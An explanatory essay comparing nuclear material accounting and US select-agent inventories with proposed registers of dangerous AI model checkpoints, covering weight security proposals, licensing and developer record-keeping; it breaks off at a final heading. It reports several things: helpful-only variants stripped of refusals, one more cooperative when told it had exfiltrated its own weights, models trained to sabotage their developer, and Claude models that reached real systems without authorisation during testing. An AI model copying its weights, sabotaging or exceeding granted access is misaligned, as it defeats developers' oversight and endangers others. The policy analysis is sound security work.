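# Nuclear material accounting and select-agent inventories as models for tracking hazardous AI checkpoints

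## What is being tracked, and why inventories exist

Material accounting means recording how much of a dangerous substance a site should hold and where each part of it is, then checking those records against a physical count. The United States runs two established systems. One, called material control and accounting (MC&A), covers nuclear material such as plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The other covers select agents and toxins, the pathogens and poisons that the government lists as severe threats to human, animal or plant health. There are now proposals to keep similar records of the most dangerous AI models. But an AI model is a set of computer files, and how much the older systems can offer depends on what an inventory is for.

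### Weights and checkpoints

The learned part of an AI model is its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts bit by bit until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without help from the company that trained it. A leading model's weights fill several terabytes, according to the *Risk Report* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in February 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for securing AI systems, puts the cost of training such a model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who gets the weights avoids both that cost and the research needed to develop the model.

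A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights. Developers save checkpoints throughout a training run so that they can restart from the last one when hardware fails and follow how the model's abilities develop. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company generally tests several "snapshots" (its word for checkpoints) during training, then judges the model's danger from both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Intermediate checkpoints are also useful to outside testers, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes checkpoints from various points in training among the things a developer could open to them.

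The number grows again after training. Anthropic's February report lists 19 Claude models, from Claude 1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and describes others, including a version for classified government networks, models that Anthropic or its customers have adapted with further training, small models that screen for misuse, and internal models for jobs such as producing training data. Anthropic offers its main models both directly and through three cloud companies, so copies of the same checkpoint are presumably stored in several firms' data centres.

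Product names do not reliably identify checkpoints. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same checkpoint, with identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. The company sells Fable to everyone with extra safeguards in fields like biology and computer security, and relaxes some of those safeguards in Mythos for customers it has vetted. A single name can also cover the released version, the snapshots that preceded it and the test variants Anthropic made from it.

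A checkpoint register would be the developer's record of its checkpoints, where the copies are, who may use them and what became of them. The closest thing Anthropic has published is an appendix to the February report, but it has a different purpose. It sorts the company's models into eight groups by risk, with notes on how customers reach them, what they can do and how they behave in tests. It does not list every model or give the number of copies. For two groups, the entry on behaviour reads "Not evaluated". Anthropic may well keep a more detailed list internally.

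### Which checkpoints are hazardous

A hazardous checkpoint is one whose abilities, or lack of safeguards, would make its theft or misuse dangerous. Most checkpoints pose little danger, because the models are weak or because anyone can buy better ones.

A checkpoint's abilities alone can be enough to make it hazardous. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. A developer's strongest checkpoint may also be one that no customer has used. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that in August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release.

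Even the weights of an ordinary released model are more dangerous than the product customers see, because whoever steals them could avoid the safeguards. Some safeguards, such as separate programs that read a conversation and block it, are outside the model, so a thief who copies the weights doesn't get those safeguards. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. *AI Security Priorities* warns that whoever obtains the weights could remove these safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that stolen weights carry the risks of openly published models, potentially with none of the mitigations.

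Some versions don't need their safeguards stripped. Developers train a model on huge amounts of text for a long time before they train it to be a well-behaved assistant. A checkpoint saved between these two phases has much of the finished model's knowledge but few of its refusals. It has had little practice following instructions, though, so it is awkward to use and a thief would have some work left to do.

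A "helpful-only" model, which the developer trains to refuse as little as possible, is more convenient for a thief. Anthropic makes one for each production model that it tests. Testers use it to measure how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon if a thief ran it or a user got around its safeguards, which they can't do if the model refuses to answer. Anthropic also uses these variants to play knowledgeable users in other safety tests and to produce training data for the programs that screen for misuse. In the company's own audit, one such variant refused almost nothing, even when instructed to refuse. The rare exceptions involved suicide methods and the handling of model weights. It was also significantly more cooperative with instructions that described it as having already copied its own weights out of the company. With each release, a developer that tests its models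 carefully therefore adds another of the files it would least want stolen.

Researchers also build models that misbehave on purpose, to test whether an audit would catch a real fault. They call these models model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Anthropic's report describes one variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to be subtly misaligned, meaning that it pursued ends its makers would not want, four variants of Claude Sonnet 4, and three of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to sabotage Anthropic. All of them derive from models weaker than the company's best at the time, so the theft of one would probably matter less than the theft of a helpful-only version of the strongest model. The more likely problem is that someone inside the company loads a sabotage-trained variant, believing it to be the ordinary model.

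Harm can also occur without theft. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reviews three incidents in which Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards for an evaluation, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A faulty setup in an outside firm's test environment had given them internet access. A list of files would hardly have caught this fault in the network around the models.

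### Why nuclear material and select agents need books

Natural uranium is mostly an isotope that cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than one per cent of it is uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises that share, and US rules call uranium "high enriched" once the share reaches 20 per cent. Plutonium, which is produced in reactors, can also sustain the reaction. Enough of either material, brought together in the right arrangement, makes a bomb. Producing high enriched uranium takes enrichment plants, and producing plutonium takes reactors and chemical separation works, all of which are expensive and hard to hide. Getting the material is therefore the hardest part of building a crude nuclear weapon, and someone who steals it avoids that part. Stealing an AI model's weights offers a similar shortcut, which is one reason people compare AI models with nuclear material.

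Pathogens are dangerous even in small amounts because they reproduce. Anyone with modest laboratory skill can grow more plague bacteria from a small sample. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the government's online text of the rules, lists 36 entries for the US health department, including the Ebola, Marburg and smallpox viruses, and eight more shared with the agriculture department, including the anthrax bacterium. Toxins such as ricin are also listed, but they do not reproduce, so the amount matters, as it does with uranium.

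The select-agent rules exempt agents in their natural environment until somebody collects or cultivates them, so the programme accounts for what laboratories hold and has never tried to account for the world's whole supply. A register of checkpoints would have a similar limit, as it could do nothing about weights that a developer has already published. The health secretary may also take a weakened strain off the list if it poses no severe threat, but the strain comes back under the rules as soon as anyone manipulates it in a way that restores its virulence. Safety training looks a little like weakening a strain, except that a thief with the weights can undo it, if *AI Security Priorities* is right. If so, a register ought to count both the safety-trained and helpful-only versions of a dangerous model as hazardous.

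Checkpoints are harder to classify than nuclear material or pathogens. Instruments can measure enrichment, and a pathogen either is or isn't on the select-agent list, but evaluators have to judge from tests whether a model could help a beginner make a known weapon. Anthropic concedes that nobody can say with full confidence whether a model has crossed this line, and it protects Claude Opus 5 as if it had.

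Accounting supplements locks and guards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, treats MC&A as one of three parts of its safeguards, alongside physical protection and information security (*Nuclear Material Control and Accounting*). Accounting helps ensure that nobody steals or diverts material from inside the site. People authorised to be there can divert material, and fences do little to stop them. Model weight security has the same weakness. Anthropic wrote in February that its protections for its stronger models did not extend to sophisticated insiders or to state-sponsored programmes that target the company specifically.

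### Where the two sets of rules come from

The NRC's accounting rules, Part 74 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 74), rest on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and date in their present form from February 1985. According to the eCFR, nearly every licensee that possesses, sends or receives one gram or more of uranium-235, uranium-233 or plutonium must meet basic record-keeping and reporting requirements. Stricter requirements apply to enrichment plants, and to other sites according to how much material they hold and how close it is to weapon grade.

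The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and production sites, is mostly outside Part 74, which covers it only where one of its facilities needs an NRC licence. At its other sites the department applies its own parallel rules, so it both owns the material and sets the bookkeeping standard. An AI developer that voluntarily kept a register would be in a similar position, but without a statute behind its rules.

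The select-agent rules came about more abruptly, after somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and US senators in the autumn of 2001 and five people died. Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act the following year. Part 73 of Title 42 implements the act for agents that threaten people, and the agriculture department has matching rules for agents that threaten animals and plants. The health and agriculture departments jointly run the scheme as the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP).

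*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines the programme for lessons about AI. It describes the programme as largely reactive, a response to terrorist incidents with known pathogens, and notes that no nationwide rules on the users of select agents existed before it. A laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or its agricultural counterpart, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), pass FBI background checks and an initial inspection, and renew its registration every three years. By 2016 the programme had suspended or revoked the registrations of about ten laboratories, when roughly 300 were registered. The paper takes this as a sign that the programme works. The suspensions and revocations show that inspectors use their powers, but they are little evidence of how many thefts or accidents inspectors have prevented.

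They point out that the rules apply from the moment a laboratory possesses an agent, including during research, long before anyone makes a product from it. This matters for hazardous checkpoints, which also exist before any release and in many cases are never released. Their main criticism is that the programme works from a list of pathogens that experts already know to be dangerous, so it misses new ones that somebody might engineer. A fixed list of checkpoints would have the same problem, because AI developers routinely produce new ones and the list would go out of date with each training run.

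### Three jobs for an inventory

The most common use of an inventory is to show that things are where they should be. The NRC treats this as the principal purpose of a physical inventory. Staff confirm that the material is in its recorded locations, which also shows whether the records are accurate.

An inventory can also reveal a loss. Continuous monitoring gives faster warning of a sudden theft, but NRC guidance rates the physical inventory as the most reliable way to detect losses spread over a long period, such as when an employee takes a little at a time.

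After a loss, the records can help with recovery. Investigators can use them to find out what is missing, how much of it, where it was last seen and who had access to it, and to recognise it when it turns up. Under the select-agent rules, a federal law-enforcement agency that seizes an agent must report the seizure to CDC or APHIS, within 24 hours for the most dangerous agents, and must later report what happened to the agent.

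Using a checkpoint register to show that things are in place looks feasible, and it would already help against the mix-up with the saboteur model. Whether a register could reveal a loss is more doubtful, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original where it was, and a later count finds nothing missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, which could mean that security has held or that nobody noticed a theft. Recovering a stolen checkpoint also may not take it away from the thief, as recovering plutonium does, because there may be other copies. With a register, police could still identify the checkpoint, and the developer would then have a fair idea of what the thief is now able to do.

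## Proposals to track dangerous checkpoints

Most people who have written about protecting dangerous AI models propose better security for the weights or licences for whoever trains them. Very few propose an inventory of checkpoints. Better security would still affect how many copies a checkpoint register had to list, and a regulator that issues licences could make a register one of the conditions.

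### Keeping the copies few

The most detailed early proposal was a report by RAND (2024), a US research organisation, on how AI developers could protect their weights from theft. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and set out five security levels. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND listed measures for each level as a rough guide, not as a standard for inspectors to enforce.

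At RAND's level 1, the developer encrypts the weights and logs which accounts use them and when. Level 2 is the first to deal with copies. The developer keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, and records all use of them in a log that nobody can edit. RAND accepts that untracked copies may still exist, for instance because a researcher copied the weights to another server to work on them. Its rules apply to those copies too, so the developer has to either stop staff from making copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them.

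That search is the closest RAND comes to a physical inventory, because staff look for what is there. But a nuclear site compares its count with its records, and RAND does not call for such records. Its summary tables include a software inventory, at level 3, but no checkpoint inventory. If a search found nine copies of a checkpoint, the security team could make sure that all nine were encrypted, but without a register it couldn't tell whether there should have been nine or eight.

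RAND's Level 3, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, reduces the number of copies of the weights. The developer keeps them in a few centrally managed places, perhaps with one copy each for training, research and the public product, and employees cannot simply make another. Outside an isolated network, employees also work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard. A register of these copies would be short enough to check by hand. RAND recommends so few because one badly protected copy undoes the protection of the rest.

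RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. People with direct access can make unlisted copies, so a developer that gives access to hundreds of staff has more need of a register and will find it harder to keep accurate.

RAND leaves out models that are already public, because guarding particular copies of them no longer achieves anything. It counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024.

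### Hardware and outside verification

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, is the closest thing to a successor to RAND's report. Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND report, co-wrote both. More than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society helped rank what the field should do next. Confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model is running, ranked fourth in importance. Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies ranked seventh, and a tamper-proof hardware module to hold the weights ranked eighth.

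The experts in RAND's report overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that it wasn't ready for production use. RAND also recommended developing hardware modules with an interface designed for AI. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* still lists both as work to be done.

None of the paper's ten top priorities is a checkpoint inventory. The participants may have assumed that a company able to secure its weights already knows where they are, or thought a list would do little to stop a thief. The auditing protocols come closest, since an auditor would presumably ask which checkpoints the company holds. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI developers, and the paper discloses that its recommendation of audits could bring Irregular business. Independent reviewers checked for bias, and the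 case for audits doesn't depend on who sells them, but people with a financial interest helped produce the ranking.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends keeping weights in very few places, in this case so that countries that agreed to limit their use of powerful models could check each other's compliance. These checks would have to cover every running copy of a model, because one hidden copy is enough to evade them. The paper proposes confining the weights to the data centre where the developer trained the model, and perhaps a few others, under security that another party to the agreement can verify.

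RAND already called for an accredited outside firm to test a developer's security from level 2 up. Under an international agreement, the developer might have to convince a rival government, which would have reason to suspect a hidden copy and wouldn't take the developer's word for the number of copies. That makes verification much harder. The paper adds, citing RAND, that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build.

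### Licensing the research

Anderson-Samways and Acharya studied the Federal Select Agent Program for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, and think it is a good precedent for licensing AI developers. Developers would need permission for high-risk research, before there was any product to regulate. By late 2021, the select-agent programme had prevented about ten experiments in its restricted category, which includes attempts to make an agent resistant to drugs.

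Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite Canada's rules as a way to address the weakness of a fixed list. Anyone who does potentially dangerous research on pathogens there needs a licence, even if the pathogen is newly engineered and on no list. Applicants must assess the risks and plan how to control them, from the design of the research to the use of its results. Canada also lists known dangerous pathogens and applies stricter rules to them. Several proposals would have based the US select-agent rules more on risk, but none has taken effect. Anderson-Samways and Acharya could not establish why, but suggest that inspectors may lack the expertise or that the CDC may fear liability if an assessment turns out to be wrong.

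A checkpoint register could combine automatic listing with case-by-case assessment. It would automatically include some checkpoints, such as the helpful-only version of any model that could help a beginner make a known weapon. For the rest, the developer would assess each new checkpoint and record the reasons for its decision. However, the developer would be judging its own models, and experience with select agents suggests that such assessments are hard even for governments. Anderson-Samways and Acharya accept this, and say it may be necessary to slow or pause AI development until better methods are available.

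The paper draws on published studies and interviews with three former CDC officials who had worked as inspectors on the select-agent programme. It acknowledges the limits of this evidence. Some of its lessons are proposals that AI experts already favoured, for which the programme is only an interesting model. The paper therefore shows that a government can license risky research, but provides much less evidence on whether licensing would work for AI. Its summary does not include inventories among the lessons, even though the select-agent rules require them.

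Belfield (2024) borrows from nuclear regulation in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A developer would notify its government before any training run that used more than a set amount of computation, and Belfield took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to be the emerging standard. Later, the developer might also have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval. It would report how it protects its weights, allow audits of its largest data centres and, eventually, need permission to release a high-risk model. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, would monitor the national regimes. Countries that didn't take part could not import the most advanced chips.

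Belfield bases the nuclear comparison on the fact that training a leading model takes huge, visible and expensive facilities, and chips that only a few companies can make. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three companies, whereas the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. This is a good argument for tracking chips and training runs but a poor one for tracking weights, because a finished model takes up a few terabytes of storage and has none of the bulk that makes a data centre easy to find. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for giant data centres.

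In one passage, Belfield likens sending weights to licensed sites to shipping low-enriched uranium to power plants. The paperwork would be similar, since both shipments would have a known sender and an approved recipient. But a dishonest power plant would still need enrichment equipment to make a bomb from low-enriched uranium, whereas a site that receives a model's weights has the whole model. The comparison would be closer if developers sent out only a version whose dangerous abilities had been removed in a way the recipient couldn't undo, which safety training doesn't achieve.

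Belfield observed in 2024 that no company met RAND's security level 3. If governments had legally required that level then, no site could have qualified to receive weights.

### Powers the US government already has

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded that the US government could not build a complete system for tracking and licensing advanced AI without a new law. They placed both the Atomic Energy Act and the Federal Select Agent Program among the "somewhat less promising" existing authorities.

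The nuclear accounting rules are based on the Atomic Energy Act, but Bullock and colleagues looked at another part of it, which forbids disclosing "Restricted Data" about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons. A powerful enough model might derive such data from public sources. The Department of Energy could therefore declare that any model failing certain safety tests is likely to produce Restricted Data, and require a permit for it under existing rules.

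The paper predicts that this proposal will run into legal trouble. Courts are very reluctant to let the government block speech in advance, and they might see a licence for models as doing that. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had compiled from public sources. A district court agreed to block publication, but the government dropped the case before an appeals court could review the decision, so the question stayed open. It might also be hard to prove that a developer had reason to believe that someone would use its model to harm the United States.

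The select-agent law is an even less likely basis for regulation. It requires the health department to set up safeguards to prevent access to listed agents for terrorism or other crimes. On a very broad reading, a model that helps someone make a listed pathogen gives them access to it, so the department could regulate the model. Bullock and colleagues doubt that the department has the expertise to regulate general-purpose AI, though it might be able to regulate models built for drug discovery or gene editing. They also think the department interprets its own powers too narrowly to try, and that courts would probably strike down any licensing system based on this law alone.

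Neither route would lead to an inventory of checkpoints. Both would regulate who may create or release a model, based on the information its users could get from it. Material accounting grew out of the Act's powers over nuclear material, which neither route uses.

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, allows the president to demand information from companies when national defence requires it. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used it to require developers of powerful general-purpose models to report on their training, their safety tests, who owned and possessed the weights, and how they protected them. This began a government record of who held the most dangerous weights, but not of how many copies existed. The Commerce Department said that it had started collecting reports by the end of January 2024, but published almost nothing about what companies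 had to include.

Bullock and colleagues rated further use of the Act as reasonably likely. However, President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the version of the Act they studied ran only until that September. Beyond the record-keeping that some state and EU laws require, a US register would probably have to be voluntary or wait for a new law.

### Accounting for agents instead of weights

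*They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?* (2026), an essay by a writer who has taught nuclear material accounting, is the only one of these proposals that starts from that field. It responds to a Department of Energy announcement that an AI system called Gordian had turned a reactor safety analysis into 208 pages of licence application material in one day, a job that takes a human team four to six weeks. A second AI system was to check whether such documents were ready for the NRC. The writer thinks Gordian is probably safe, but complains that nobody outside the project has a formal way to confirm this or to notice if a later system had more freedom.

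The essay argues that weights are the wrong thing to account for. It proposes to track AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence, using tools and sometimes a memory of earlier work. For each agent, the books would hold three things:

- its identity, fixed by cryptography so that it survives restarts;
- its capability state, meaning what it can currently do, including its memory, its tools and whether it may copy itself;
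- its lineage, the full history of which agents it came from and how it has changed.

The number of agents could change only when someone creates an agent, one agent splits into two, two agents merge into one, or an agent ends without a successor. Operators would have to declare these events, and any undeclared change would count as an anomaly. The essay also adapts "continuity of knowledge", nuclear inspectors' term for an unbroken record of what has happened to material. An agent would lose trust whenever its logs failed and regain it after an independent check. If trust fell below a set level, the system would automatically restrict the agent.

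A register that identified models by their weights alone would treat Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model, although their safeguards differ. New tools can also make a model more dangerous without changing its weights.

Theft is different because a thief who takes the weights can supply the tools and memory, and has no use for the agent's identity or its logs. The weights therefore still need protecting, and an account that left them out would miss the danger that most concerns the security proposals. The essay is also only a sketch. It says that one could write a material balance equation for agents, with alarm thresholds based on measurement error, but doesn't give one or explain how an inspector would find an undeclared agent.

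Lineage would be the easiest part to use in a checkpoint register. A helpful-only model, the public version and the deliberately misaligned variants that researchers train usually share an ancestor. If investigators found stolen weights, the lineage record would help them work out which version they had and which other checkpoints the thief might be able to recreate from it.

### What developers record and publish

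Developers already have software that records much of what a security register of checkpoints would need. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes how programs such as MLflow and Weights & Biases save the settings, data references and results of each training run, so that a developer can trace a checkpoint back to its origins. A model registry tracks versions and which ones are ready for use. It also holds derived checkpoints, such as small sets of add-on weights and "student" models trained to imitate larger ones. Software teams built these tools to reproduce results and release the right version. A security register would also need to record who may use each checkpoint, where the copies are and what happened to them. The register itself would need strong protection, because a thief could use it to locate checkpoints. RAND cites a January 2024 press report of frequent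 critical flaws in MLflow.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which reports on further training of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a central registry divided into training runs, the files they produced, deployments and tests, with running totals for each. Every stage also saves a small record, called a manifest, next to its output, so the history of a folder of weights is available even if the central registry is not. Manifests could also be useful in a security register, because anyone who found a stray copy of the weights could see where it came from, provided the manifest had been kept with it. The group's purpose was to trace its results, and security mattered little because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

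This registry records how each file was produced but doesn't rate its danger, and the appendix to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report omits the number of copies, so neither is a register of hazardous checkpoints. They may be the closest public equivalents, although developers publish a great deal and a fuller list could exist. Developers may also have good reasons to keep such a list private.

Public information about who can access which checkpoints is similarly scarce. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), part of a comparison of eight developers by an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, lists one outside researcher with employee-level access. He is Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, who received it in 2024 for a study of whether models fake good behaviour. The comparison also found that Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai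 had published the weights of leading models, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had published only those of weaker models. Outside access to unpublished checkpoints may grow because it lets evaluators follow how a model's abilities change during training, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out. The register would need to include each evaluator who receives this access.

IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that whenever developers begin using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, they write a report arguing that this is safe. They would share the information about insider threats mainly with regulators, in confidence, which would also be a sensible way to handle a list of where copies of a model are stored. The reports would cover models that the public never sees, such as the "Model 2" that Anthropic was reportedly using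 in August 2026. But IAPS suggests that they can generally focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model, so they would probably leave out a helpful-only checkpoint from the previous year that is still stored on a research server.

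## What gets counted: grams, vials or files

A developer would have to decide what one entry stands for before adding that leftover checkpoint to a list. A file may be stored in several copies, some of them also running, and dozens of people and programs may have permission to read it. Nuclear sites and biological laboratories had to make a similar choice. They count in different units, mainly because bacteria can multiply in a warm flask, while the amount of plutonium in a sealed can stays the same.

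### Nuclear material: weight, adjusted for danger

A nuclear site keeps its accounts by weight. For each lot, it records the total weight of the element, such as uranium, and the weight of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Both figures are needed to describe the material. A hundred kilograms of uranium at 5 per cent enrichment and ten kilograms at 50 per cent each contain five kilograms of uranium-235, but only the second lot is highly enriched.

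Some sites hold several materials, and a plain total of plutonium and uranium would reveal little about the danger. US rules therefore use a weighted total, the formula kilogram. The definition in eCFR's *General Provisions* for nuclear accounting is:

formula grams = grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts only if it is in high enriched uranium. A site with 2 kilograms of uranium-235 in that form and 1.4 kilograms of plutonium has 2 + 2.5 × 1.4 = 5.5 formula kilograms. Five or more formula kilograms make a "formula quantity", which is subject to the strictest accounting rules, although neither material would reach that threshold by itself.

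Below this are two categories with lighter rules, for material of moderate and low strategic significance. For a site that holds only one kind of material, the thresholds are:

| Category | Uranium-235 at 20% enrichment or more | Plutonium or uranium-233 | Uranium-235 at 10% to just under 20% | Uranium-235 above natural but under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula quantity | 5,000 g or more | 2,000 g or more | does not apply | does not apply |
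| Moderate | more than 1,000 g | more than 500 g | 10,000 g or more | does not apply |
| Low | more than 15 g | more than 15 g | more than 1,000 g | 10,000 g or more |

For mixed holdings, plutonium counts 2.5 times as much as uranium-235 in the top category, twice as much in the middle one and the same in the lowest. The 2.5 is a regulator's convention, not an exact figure.

Another unit, the effective kilogram, counts enrichment more heavily. For most uranium, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A hundred kilograms at 5 per cent enrichment is 0.25 effective kilograms, while ten kilograms at 50 per cent is 2.5, although both contain the same amount of uranium-235.

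The rules also depend on how easily a thief could carry the material. Strategic material directly usable in a bomb normally belongs to Category IA, which requires faster detection. It drops to Category IB if it is too large to hide on a person, if a sealed item weighs 50 kilograms or more, or if each container holds so little that a thief would need many trips to collect five formula kilograms. No checkpoint would qualify for Category IB, because several terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive.

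### Sealed items and the significant quantity

Weighing everything at each count would be slow, so sites turn as much of the material as they can into items. An item is a discrete quantity or container that is not in processing and has its own identity and a known content. Under eCFR's *Special Nuclear Material of Moderate Strategic Significance*, a site gives each item a unique identification and records its location and how much it contains. After staff measure a container and put a tamper-evident seal on it, they can rely on that measurement as long as the seal is intact. eCFR's *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material*, which covers the most dangerous holdings, likewise lets staff check a sample of sealed items for presence and integrity without opening them all.

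In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA distinguishes material in item form, such as fuel assemblies, from material in bulk form, such as liquids, powders or large numbers of pellets without individual identities. Measurement error distorts the accounts most when material is in bulk form. Checkpoints are always in item form, so developers don't have this problem.

International inspectors also need to know how large a loss to look for. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium or uranium-233, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to below 20 per cent. These figures allow for material lost during manufacture.

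Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains why the significant quantity is not the minimum a bomb requires, though people often take it for that. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. A US formula quantity of plutonium is only 2 kilograms. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted 4 kilograms, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency, which is chronically short of money, would need a much larger budget. The number therefore depends partly on politics and budgets. A threshold for hazardous checkpoints would come under similar pressure, since a developer that set it lower would have more files to guard.

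Mass has no useful counterpart in AI. Counting nuclear material in formula kilograms works because the danger adds up, so a thief who steals two half-kilogram lots of plutonium has a kilogram. A second copy of a checkpoint creates another place to steal it from, but a thief who already has one copy gains nothing from another. File size is also a poor guide to danger, because developers can compress a model to a fraction of its size and keep most of its abilities. The idea of categories may carry over, provided that developers assign them to each checkpoint based on what it can do and not on the total amount at a site.

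### Select agents: milligrams for toxins, containers for pathogens

Laboratories keep one kind of record for toxins and another for pathogens. Under eCFR's *§ 121.17 Records*, which has counterparts for human and plant diseases, a laboratory must record the initial and current amount of each toxin in a unit such as milligrams. It must also record the quantity, date, purpose and user each time someone uses the toxin, and the amount, date and person responsible each time someone destroys any. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Exclusion Guidance Document*, most of the rules don't apply to a researcher who holds no more than 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxins or 1,000 milligrams of abrin, a plant poison.

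Pathogens have no such minimum, and because they multiply, a laboratory doesn't record how many bacteria it has. It records containers:

- the name of the agent and its strain, or a reference to its genetic sequence;
- how many vials or tubes the laboratory acquired, when and from whom;
- the building, room and freezer;
- who took the agent out of storage, who returned it, and when;
- what the agent was for and what finally became of it.

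A checkpoint register would have to record similar information about each stored copy. The laboratory also keeps a current list of everyone the government has approved for access and a log of who enters the rooms.

The container records cover only pathogens in long-term storage. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* (2022) describes this as storage that keeps the agent alive for future use, usually in a freezer or as freeze-dried material. An agent is generally in long-term storage if it is not part of a current experiment or if nobody has touched it for a significant time. The guidance gives 30 days as an example, and a laboratory can define a different period if an experiment calls for it. High concentration is another sign of long-term storage. If a technician takes a concentrated vial from the freezer, uses a little to start cultures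 and puts it back, the vial is still in long-term storage.

The diluted cultures are working stock, which the laboratory does not have to list in its inventory. Counting dishes that a researcher fills on Monday and destroys on Friday would take a lot of work, and the count would be out of date almost at once. Working stock must still stay in a registered place, only approved people may handle it, and the laboratory should be able to explain why the material counts as working stock. Toxins are not exempt, because it is always useful to know how much is left in a vial.

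Even in storage, not every vial needs its own number. In the guidance's example, a laboratory may give one reference number to 14 vials of lung tissue from infected mice in the same experiment, as long as the linked record shows 14 vials and staff note each one they remove. The laboratory must still be able to account for every vial.

Nuclear sites have a similar exemption for short-lived items. At sites with material of moderate strategic significance, the programme that tracks individual items from day to day excludes those that exist for less than 14 days. These items are still covered by the physical inventory of all nuclear material on the site, which takes place at least every nine months, whereas a laboratory's working stock never has to appear in an inventory.

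### How something leaves the books

A stored pathogen leaves the inventory when a laboratory uses it up, transfers it or destroys it. The laboratory records which happened and keeps the record for three years. Nuclear sites likewise record shipments, waste and releases to the environment, and count them as removals in the balance equation.

A laboratory can also have a weakened strain excluded from the regulations. It has to present evidence, including the strain's history of not causing disease, the genetic changes that weaken it and the results of tests in animals or plants. The Federal Select Agent Program also considers how often the strain reverts to its dangerous form and how hard it would be to engineer it back.

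The third way out is inactivation, which kills the agent but leaves something that researchers can study. Heat, radiation and chemicals can all do this. The laboratory must first validate the procedure, even a published one, with its own tests, by treating the agent and then trying to make it grow. The lead scientist then signs a certificate for each sample with the date and the method. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on inactivation, the scientist may not sign in advance and need not be present for the inactivation, but is responsible for confirming that staff used the procedure correctly. The certificate must go with the sample if it moves to another institution.

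The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2018) requires the signature before the material leaves the registered space, and warns that deliberately making a false statement may be a federal crime.

A certificate still does not prove that no live agent remains. The Federal Select Agent Program acknowledges in its *Guidance on the Inactivation or Removal of Select Agents and Toxins* that complete inactivation is impossible to guarantee, and it introduced these rules after earlier failures. The amount of further testing depends on the method. For chemically killed Ebola virus, a laboratory might test one sample in ten, or only the controls. If it has merely filtered the agent out of a fluid, the programme expects it to test every sample, because filtering does not kill the agent and some may have got through.

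### Which file, and how many copies

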